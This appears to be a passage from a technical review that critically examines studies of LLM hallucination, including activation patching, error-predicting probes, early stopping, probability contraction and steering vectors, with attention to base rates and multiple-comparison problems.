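A jump like this is unavoidable once the texts differ. After one run has produced "Nay" and another "Yang", the next piece of each name has to differ, whether or not either name is right. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that a difference that first arises when a token is randomly sampled can't be evidence of an earlier hidden commitment.

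The first token doesn't always determine whether a completion will be true or false. In the paper's Amazon example, the true completion begins "it is called the Amazon River" and only later includes the correction that the river doesn't flow through Europe. The false one begins "it has a significant impact". Both start with "it", so the two runs were still identical after one token.

The prompts also invite an answer in the first few words, whereas the drift hypothesis is about biographies that stay accurate for several sentences before they go wrong. Even a real jump in these short completions wouldn't test that hypothesis.

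### Swapping the states

Akarlar ran the patching on eight of the 27 prompts, with three trials each, so every condition had 24 trials. Each patch replaced the newest token's residual stream at one layer, just after the first generated token. Akarlar repeated this at all 28 layers and in both directions.

Copying a false run's state into a true run produced a false answer most often at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials. Copying a true run's state into a false run corrected the answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

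All three controls tested repair. A true state from a different prompt repaired 12.5% of false runs, as did a state from another false run of the same prompt. Sampling the prompt again with no patch gave a true answer 10.4% of the time. The paper has no separate control for corruption and compares it with the same 10.4%, but how often the model is right by chance is a poor guide to how often it would have been wrong by chance.

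The paper's full results give some idea of the missing figure. Without any patch, 297 of the 540 samples from the 27 prompts were false (55%) and 175 were true (32%). If each trial was in effect a new attempt at the prompt, a patch that did nothing would seem to corrupt more than half of the true runs.

A sharper check is possible, because the paper also lists how many trials at each layer ended in neither a true nor a false answer. These are the averages over all 28 layers:

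| Patch | True | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state into a false run | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| False state into a true run | 15% | 17% | 68% |

The two rows are practically the same. If the copied state controlled the answer, the first row should contain mostly true answers and the second mostly false ones. If the run's own opening controlled it, the reverse should hold. The patches probably did very little, and the model answered the prompt afresh each time. The two influences could also have cancelled out almost exactly, but that is far less likely. Akarlar reports that corruption was on average 4.3 times as common as repair, which is roughly the ratio of false answers to true ones in either row.

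Another experiment in the paper suggests the same thing. Akarlar fixed the layer at 20 and varied the patched step from 0 to 4. Corruption was between 58% and 67% at every step. But step 0 comes before the first generated token, when the true and false runs have identical hidden states. A patch there replaces a vector with a copy of itself, yet well over half of the true runs were still counted as corrupted.

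The exact base rate depends on whether the patched runs kept their original first token. If they did, the right comparison is how often a true run turns false when the model continues from that token without a patch, which could be well below 55%. It is hard to see how such runs could have produced the results above, though, because a true run that had already written "Nay" would need to turn into "Yangon". Akarlar has published the code, so anyone could run the missing control.

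The 10.4% figure for resampling is also puzzlingly low. The paper doesn't list the eight prompts it used for patching, but even the eight with the fewest true answers average 16% in the full results. The 10.4% comes from only 5 true answers in 48, so it could be bad luck. The discrepancy matters because the strongest repair rate, 33.3%, is well above 10.4% but about the same as the 32% for all 27 prompts.

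### The best of 28 layers

With 24 trials, one more success raises a rate by about 4 points. Suppose that the layer made no difference and every patch had a 16% chance of ending in a true answer. The standard deviation of the rates across layers would then be

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 24) = 0.075

or 7.5 points. The actual figure was 6.5. For corruption, chance alone predicts about 9.5 points and the actual figure was 9.1. The layers therefore vary no more than identical layers would, and there is roughly an even chance that the luckiest of 28 would reach 33.3% for repair. The same goes for 87.5% corruption. Akarlar's test of the repair rate against the baseline gives p = 0.025, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best layer. Akarlar does call these results exploratory, and recommends at least 100 trials per condition with the layers chosen in advance.

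The paper reports several different results for the same condition, patching at layer 20 just after the first token. The corruption rate is 87.5% in the comparison of layers and 58.3% in a later experiment. The repair rate is 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% or 33.3%, depending on the experiment, though the 33.3% figure may be for layer 24.

This undermines the finding that repair needs sustained effort. When Akarlar patched layer 20 over more consecutive steps, repair rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) with one step to 33.3% (8 of 24) with four. But 12.5% is the lowest of the four figures for the one-step condition, and starting from 29.2% would leave almost no rise. Corruption also rose with longer patches, from 58.3% to 75%. Some rise would be expected anyway, because copying four consecutive states from a run that outputs "Naypyidaw" nearly determines the answer.

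### Breaking and repairing are different tests

Even a real asymmetry wouldn't need a basin to explain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching to break a behaviour and patching to restore it are not symmetric. Suppose the right answer requires two components, A and B, to both work. Corrupting A in a true run is then enough to break the answer, but restoring A alone in a false run doesn't fix it, because B is still wrong. Corruption would look easier than repair even if the model had no tendency to stay in a false state. If either component were enough by itself, repair would look easier.

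This is also relevant to the DNA-copying experiment, where wrong letters did more harm than corrected letters did good. Every edited sequence had an unedited counterpart, so the base-rate problem doesn't arise. But the imbalance could still occur because the task requires several things to go right at once.

### The state before the first word

Akarlar's evidence for prompt commitment is a correlation of 0.776 between the predicted and actual shares of false completions. The predictions came from a linear probe trained on the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 15, and Akarlar tested the probe by leaving out one prompt at a time.

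However, the share of false completions varied by category: 89% for invented things, 50% for false premises, 23% for plain facts and 0% for two-step questions. A probe could get a high correlation just by recognising the type of prompt. Guessing each prompt's share from the average of the other prompts in its category ignores the model, yet it does better than the probe, with a correlation of 0.84 with the published results.

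Akarlar checked this by testing the probe within single categories:

| Prompts | Number | Average share false | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 22 | 89% | −0.05 |
| False premises | 14 | 50% | −0.20 |
| Plain facts | 14 | 23% | 0.45 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, although the one for plain facts comes close (p = 0.066) and could be a real effect that 14 prompts were too few to establish. When Akarlar pooled plain facts and false premises, the correlation was 0.425 and significant, but the two categories have different averages, and a prompt's category alone gives a correlation of 0.47.

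Akarlar accepts that the probe mainly picks up differences between types of prompt, and interprets this as the model choosing a "regime" when it reads the prompt. A simpler reading is that the hidden state represents what the prompt is about, as it must, and that some types of prompt are riskier for this model. The probe already had a correlation of 0.621 at the lowest layer, where the state reflects little more than the token itself. Some of the signal may come from surface features, such as the equals sign at the end of a sum.

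Larger studies avoid this problem by using questions of one kind, and their results vary. In *Detection Without Correction*, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B's state before the first token had an AUROC of only 0.63 on 500 trivia questions. Bhatnagar's question-only probe scored 0.87 on the same question set with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 for chat models on multiple-choice questions. Adding the first generated token improved their probes by only 0.005 on average. So the state before the first word carries some information about whether an answer will be right, beyond the type of question, although Akarlar's probe isn't good evidence for this.

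### Patching in larger models

No one seems to have repeated Akarlar's experiment on a larger model, but several studies have run parts of it.

The closest test of the asymmetry is a control in a study of refusals. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B. In one run they asked for the answer, and in the other they told the model to give the wrong option. Patching a single position flipped the answer in every case, in both directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching restored the right answer in 83% of generated outputs and produced the wrong one in 100%, a much smaller gap than Akarlar's. The models gave these wrong answers on instruction, so they aren't hallucinations, but the results show that a false answer isn't always harder to undo than a true one.

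The choice of layer also seems to matter less than what the patch contains. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports patching hidden states at the layer where the right answer was easiest to read from them. In 44 cases with Llama 3.1 8B, a state from a run about the same fact did 84 points better than one from a run about a different fact. Patching another layer in the same band made no difference on average. This is stronger evidence than Akarlar's that a patch can carry a particular answer, though it doesn't show when the model went wrong.

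Patching cannot easily show when an error begins. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), a model received retrieved text that either supported or contradicted the right answer. Patching the state at an early step of the answer restored the right answer's advantage much more than patching the states over the retrieved text. This does not establish that the error begins at the start of the answer because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a late state already includes the effects of everything before it. The patch may work there because it carries information the model gathered from the supportive text, so the error could still have begun when the model read the contradictory text.

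### Recovering answers from failed reasoning

High repair rates can also come from trying many patches. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems. They copied the hidden state of one token from a step-by-step solution into a run where the model had to answer at once. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer, often even when the step-by-step solution was wrong.

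That figure needs context because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers. In Llama, which has 32 layers, a 100-token solution allows about 1,600 patches. If each patch had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The average success rate is more informative. It was 20% to 34%, depending on the model and the depth of the layer, while the models answered correctly 9% and 20% of the time without a patch. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, about a fifth of the patches still worked.

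So patching does repair some errors here, but it may not do so by supplying the answer. Patches from verbs and names succeeded most often, and they tended to make the model write out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Writing out the reasoning would raise accuracy even if the copied state contained nothing about the solution.

Successful patches were much rarer when the step-by-step solution was wrong. They also became rarer towards the end of a solution, falling from 34% for the first quarter of the tokens to 22% for the last quarter in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures average over all the problems, most of which the model had solved correctly, so the decline may not reflect a gradual loss of useful information.

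### Where longer answers turn

A false answer can begin with a first token that fits the right one. Yeom and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions, without patching. They looked at false answers where the model had given at least 20% probability to first tokens that fit the right answer. In about 80% of these, the model's first token did fit, and the answer went wrong afterwards. For example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. The first token is therefore a poor guide to where an answer went wrong. But this is weak evidence against an early commitment, because a model that writes "Adam" may have been going to write "Levine" all along.

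A better way to find the turning point is the test for a critical window, in which the model finishes the answer many times from each token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and found single tokens at which the model's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.2 3B and combined it with changes to the hidden states. In their main example, a book costs 25.00 and sells for 25.75, a 3% profit. The model gets the cost right, but at token 114 it writes that it will now calculate the "loss". Until that word, the model could still reach the right answer, but afterward it nearly always concludes that there was a 3% loss.

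Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model back to the right answer by adding a vector to its hidden states from a given token onwards. From the success rate, they subtracted the share of runs that would have reached that answer anyway, a correction that Akarlar's corruption rates lack. Adding the vector worked fairly well up to token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across the tokens of this answer, its success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the right answer without the vector.

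This is better evidence for an abrupt switch than Akarlar's, and the switch comes more than a hundred tokens into the answer instead of at the start. The evidence is still limited, because the steering experiment covered only four problems, chosen because the model was uncertain about them. They were also calculations, in which one wrong word can determine everything that follows. Biographies have few words like that, and nobody appears to have run the same test on them.

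## Attempts to stop the change

If a model drifts into hallucination, someone who notices the change should be able to stop it. Researchers have tried to do so by editing the text, adjusting the token probabilities and changing the activations. Editing the text is crude but works. Success with the activations would be more informative about drift, but those results are much weaker.

### Ending the answer sooner

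Because the early facts in Llama 2's biographies were the most reliable, Spataru and colleagues tried cutting the biographies short. As a benchmark, they first ended each one at its drift point, the point that best separates true facts from false ones. Finding that point requires the fact-checker's labels, so a live system couldn't do it. They then tested two rules that need no labels.

The rule that needs less computation ends the biography as soon as the end-of-text token, which a model produces when it has finished, is among the five (or ten) most likely next tokens, even if the model would have carried on. The rule that needs more computation scores each sentence by how much the biography disagrees with three new ones at that point. It cuts the biography just before the first sentence whose score is 30%, 50% or 70% higher than the opening sentence's.

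These are the averages per biography. The counts of true and false facts follow from the published totals and accuracy, and the last column compares the approximate computation with that of writing the biography once:

| Method | True facts | False facts | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 19.6 | 24.3 | 44.6% | 1 |
| Stop at the drift point | 8.2 | 1.8 | 81.7% | 0.2 |
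| Stop when the end token is in the top five | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58.0% | 0.5 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top ten | 3.8 | 1.6 | 70.3% | 0.1 |
| Cut at a 70% rise in disagreement | 11.4 | 6.2 | 64.8% | 9 |
| Cut at a 50% rise | 9.1 | 4.3 | 67.6% | 8 |
| Cut at a 30% rise | 6.8 | 2.9 | 70.2% | 6 |
| Choose the best of five sentences, full length | 21.4 | 18.8 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Choose the best of five, cut at a 50% rise | 11.5 | 5.6 | 67.2% | 19 |

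Even with the labels, cutting the text at the drift point removed 58% of the true facts along with 92% of the false ones. The strictest version of the simple rule left fewer than four true facts per biography.

Accuracy depends on where the text is cut. The 50% disagreement rule left about as much text as the top-five rule, and that text was 10 points more accurate. But the main comparison doesn't include a rule that stops after a fixed number of sentences. Such a rule would also improve accuracy, without any monitoring, because accuracy falls over the course of these biographies. The disagreement rule is triggered by a rise in disagreement from the first sentence, so it might never stop a biography like Steve Cummins's, which is false almost from the start.

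Outside biographies, stopping early gave mixed results. Spataru and colleagues also had Llama 2 write 5,000 Wikipedia-style articles and compared them with the real ones, using four automatic scores. The top-five rule shortened the average article from 223 tokens to 60, which raised two scores and lowered the other two.

Shortening the output also helps a more accurate model less. Asking GPT-4o for a biography of 100 words instead of 500 would remove four-fifths of the text and raise accuracy by four points.

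### Choosing sentences and asking for help

Spataru and colleagues also tried to improve the text without shortening it much. The model wrote five versions of each sentence, and the program kept the one that agreed best with other samples and didn't repeat an earlier sentence. This reranking raised accuracy from 44.6% to 53.3% while keeping the text at nearly full length. It also improved all four scores on the Wikipedia articles, but it took about 40 times as much computation.

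The gain is some evidence against the model entering a state in which it can only make things up, because all five versions would then be invented and the program would have nothing better to choose. However, the program chose sentences from the beginning of the biography onwards, so the improvement may have come mostly from the early part.

Letting the model consult an outside source was less effective. Spataru and colleagues let Llama 2 ask questions of Atlas, a smaller model that looks up documents. With one question per biography, accuracy was 43.9%, slightly below the baseline. With unlimited questions it rose to 54.4%, but the biographies were less than half as long, and 54 of the 500 contained no facts at all. Llama 2 asked many unnecessary questions and handled wrong replies badly. Sometimes, after finishing the biography, it made up an explanation of how the lookup tool worked. It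 had learned to use the tool from a single example in the prompt, so this failure is weak evidence about models trained to search.

All of these methods would help if models state their more reliable facts first, whatever causes the later hallucinations. To learn about the cause, researchers have to intervene before the false words are in the text.

### Lowering the risk of a bad token

One such test, in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, changes the token probabilities. It lowers the risk (the variance of the disagreement δ between the model and its oracle) and leaves the bias (the average of δ) alone. At selected tokens, it replaces the model's probabilities p_M with

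q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average disagreement before the change. The squared term takes probability away from any token whose disagreement is far from μ, and a larger λ takes away more. By itself this would usually shift the average, so a program adjusts ν until the average is μ again. It also sets λ to bring the variance down to a chosen fraction, such as half.

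An invented case with three candidate tokens shows the effect of halving the variance. (With only two candidates, fixing the average would fix both probabilities, and nothing could change.)

| Token | Oracle | Model | After the contraction | Model at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 14% | 23% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

Token C, the blunder, loses half its probability, but so does token B, even though the oracle rates it more highly than the model does. Chakrabarti chose this symmetry because a method that removed only the bad tokens would pass the oracle's answer to the model, and any improvement could come from that.

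The contraction starts where the oracle is confident in a token that the model underrates by an unusual amount, which led to changes at 16 to 48 tokens in answers of about 256. Chakrabarti then compared the share of false claims in the rest of the answer with and without the contraction:

| Model | All answers | Test answers, unchanged | Test answers, contracted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
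| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 54% | 22% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 46% | 12% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 35% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 22% | 9% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 41% | 61% | 39% | 35% |

These effects are large, and they don't come from saying less, since the answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. But the figures are probably too high, because Chakrabarti reports only the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only about 20 test answers.

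The test answers were also all selected from answers that already contained an error. If this made them unusually bad, any change that led the model to draw new tokens would seem to help. This isn't an obvious problem for five models, whose unchanged test answers were no worse than their answers in general. OLMo's unchanged test answers were much worse than its answers in general, and the contraction only brought them back to its usual error rate.

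A second version of the test does have this problem. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive false claims and applied the contraction only to the tokens between them. The second claim then came out true in 21% to 60% of cases, which Chakrabarti counts as false claims prevented. But Chakrabarti chose only pairs whose second claim was false in the unchanged answer, so letting the model try again would have fixed some of them. In answers that mix true and false claims, 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's claims after a false one are true, compared with 21% to 28% of the second claims under the contraction. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are 40% without the contraction and 50% to 52% with it, and for Qwen3-8B they are 50% without it and 33% to 39% with it. On the whole, the contraction did no better than another try.

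The main test also lacks a comparison with a lower temperature. The models drew from their full probabilities at a temperature of 1, which allows many blunders. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the probability of token C slightly more than the contraction does, and it needs no oracle. Chakrabarti argues that changing the temperature would also shift the bias, so it couldn't isolate the risk. That is a good reason to use the contraction in an experiment, but a practical remedy has to work better than lowering the temperature.

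The method is impractical because it needs an oracle. For the Qwen3 models, the oracle was Qwen3-32B, so correcting the 4B model meant running a model eight times its size at every step. Anyone able to run the larger model could have it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling on what such a controller could achieve.

This result supports the view that many false claims begin with a bad choice at particular tokens. A gradual drift would be harder to reverse by changing one token in ten, but it could still be possible because every later hidden state depends on the tokens already chosen.

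### Steering away from a basin

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states at one or more layers. Li and colleagues helped popularise this in 2023 with inference-time intervention, which improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by adjusting selected attention heads.

A constant push can damage answers that needed no correction, so Cherukuri and Varshney push harder when the estimated risk of hallucination is higher. Their vector points from the average state of false answers to the average state of true ones. A small trained function sets the strength of the push based on how close the state is to the centre of the hallucination basin and whether it gets closer from one layer to the next.

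The published algorithm sets the strength once, from the input, before generation starts, so the strength would not change if the model began to drift 50 tokens later.

The evidence that steering works is limited. Cherukuri and Varshney tested it on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and show the estimated probability of hallucination only as curves, with no numbers in the text. A classifier estimates that probability from the model's hidden states. If the classifier's weights are w, adding αv to a hidden state changes the classifier's score by α(w · v) before the model has written anything. The classifier learned to separate the same two groups that define v, so adding αv should lower the score almost automatically. A fair test would count the false statements in the steered answers and check how many true ones remained.

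### Getting a model to admit ignorance

Steering has worked better when the model can safely say that it doesn't know. For *Where Confabulation Lives* (2025), Ardoin, Cai and Wunder wrote roughly 1,500 prompts about real and invented things, including people, proteins, airports and diseases. When asked about "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, Llama 3 8B listed headaches and facial pain among its early signs. With steering, it replied that there was no such disorder.

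The vector came from prompts about celebrities but also worked on the other topics. Steering with it made the model invent less or more, depending on the direction, until very strong steering apparently disrupted the output. Ardoin and colleagues report these effects mainly as curves. At moderate strengths, the model still answered questions about real things. At extreme strengths, it responded that it did not know real things either, and some of its output became repetitive or incoherent. Qwen2.5 7B showed more of these side effects than the 14B version.

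The side effects could be worse than the curves show, because the automatic judge checked only whether a reply contained information about the subject. If steering had made the model give the wrong year for a real album, the judge would have counted that as a normal answer.

The timing doesn't suggest drift. The best vector came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the model invents mainly in reaction to the question. Later tokens showed the same general tendency. These results fit prompt commitment for questions about unknown names, but Matthew Perry is a known name. There is no obvious reason why a vector that separates real names from invented ones would respond when a biography of a real person names the wrong college.

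A newer attempt shows how this sort of steering can backfire. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish known from unknown names. The best single feature did so with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not change when the model declined to answer. Switching off 200 features together had a large effect, four to eight standard deviations beyond that of switching off random features.

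When Vicentino had Claude check the answers, wrong answers about known names had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none, even though the result is a success by the usual statistical standard. The features did influence the model's behaviour, and removing them made it invent more. Few answers were correct to begin with, but the rise in wrong ones is reason enough to check correctness directly in any steering experiment.

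### Predicting errors without controlling them

In the most thorough of these tests, the activations predicted errors fairly well, but steering had almost no effect. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions from four medical datasets in *Readable but Not Controllable*. Their probes predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. They then changed the neurons most closely linked to errors and tried steering along two directions that separate right answers from wrong ones.

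Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.004 just included zero. Stronger steering didn't make the models more accurate, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect, but the larger tests showed no advantage either.

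Part of the explanation may be that the probes had learned which dataset a question came from. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of the questions wrong in one exam dataset and only 5% wrong in a set of automatically generated questions. The main AUROCs pool all four datasets. From the published error rates, one can work out the score of a guesser that knows only the dataset:

| Model | Dataset alone | Probe |
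|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The probe hardly beats the guesser for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. Meditron's probes scored only 0.61 and 0.58 within the two exam datasets. A direction that represents "this looks like an exam question" can predict errors well, but steering against it won't give the model medical knowledge. Llama's probe scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the same two datasets, so it clearly found something more, but steering didn't help there either.

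Single-layer steering may also have failed because of redundancy. A probe on 500 random neurons from the best layer did almost exactly as well as the best probe. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, later layers can still get it from the rest even if steering changes a few of them. Vankadaru and colleagues note that steering several layers at once might therefore work.

### Why a useful signal can be a useless lever

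A probe can predict whether a model will answer truthfully even if steering along the probe's direction barely changes the answer. Suppose the model is choosing between a true word and a false one, and the true word's lead in score is u · h, where h is the hidden state and u is a vector set by the model's weights. The probe computes a different quantity, w · h. The two can be correlated across thousands of answers because both depend on how hard the question is. But steering adds αw to h, which changes the lead by only α(u · w). If u and w are nearly at right angles, steering can change the probe's score a lot while hardly affecting the choice of word.

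An edit also has to make the true word score higher than the false one. If the false word scores 5.0 and the true word 4.2, an edit that narrows the gap to 0.1 still leaves the false word with the higher score.

*DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2026) examines earlier attempts to reduce hallucination in models that describe images. Those methods compared a model's hidden states as it read true and false captions, then removed from its weights the directions in which they differed. But when the edited model wrote its own captions, the gap between the false word and the true one usually stayed almost the same. Missing knowledge wasn't always the problem, because the true word was often among the model's top five candidates when it read a false caption. The edit was also associated with reduced attention to the image.

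Lee and colleagues add directions taken from the model's own writing, based on how its hidden state changes over the few tokens up to the first false object. They report consistently fewer false objects. This would support the drift hypothesis if the changes just before the false object were responsible. But their method also uses the changes at the false word itself and comparisons between pairs of images, so the overall improvement doesn't show that the earlier changes mattered.

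### What a working controller would need

A controller for drift would monitor the hidden states and intervene only when the risk rose, so it would need enough warning to act in time. The best text-based detector on RAGTruth took 11.5 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, by which time a false name has already been written. A system could instead hold back each sentence until it has been checked and, if it fails the check, return to the last safe point and try again. This would add delay but make early warning less important.

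False alarms are harder to avoid. Obeso and colleagues' best probe flagged 10% of the true names when set to catch 70% of the false ones. That is good enough for a tool that underlines doubtful words. But if the system stopped the answer at the first alarm, an answer with 20 true names and no errors would have about an 88% chance of being cut short, assuming independent alarms.

For steering, the arithmetic depends on the detector's precision P, the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose that steering repairs a wrong answer with probability s and spoils a right one with probability d. It does more good than harm only if

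P · s > (1 − P) · d

In the medical study, Llama 3.1 8B got 21% of the questions wrong. A detector set to catch 90% of those errors had a precision of 41% and flagged a third of the correct answers. To break even, steering after every alarm would have to repair flagged errors at 1.4 times the rate at which it spoiled flagged correct answers. If the model had got 5% wrong, with the same detector, the ratio would be about 7. Steering therefore has to be gentler on a more accurate model, because more of the flagged answers are correct.

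The controller also needs a target to steer the model towards. When Zur and colleagues steered a maths solution, they could restore the right answer only while the model still had a fair chance of reaching it unaided. If the model has learned a fact but is about to get it wrong, the target is that fact, and a well-timed intervention might be enough. If the model never learned the fact, the controller can at best make it look the fact up, leave it out or acknowledge that it lacks the answer. A probe that detects only a high risk of error can't distinguish these cases, so the controller can't use it alone to choose the right action.
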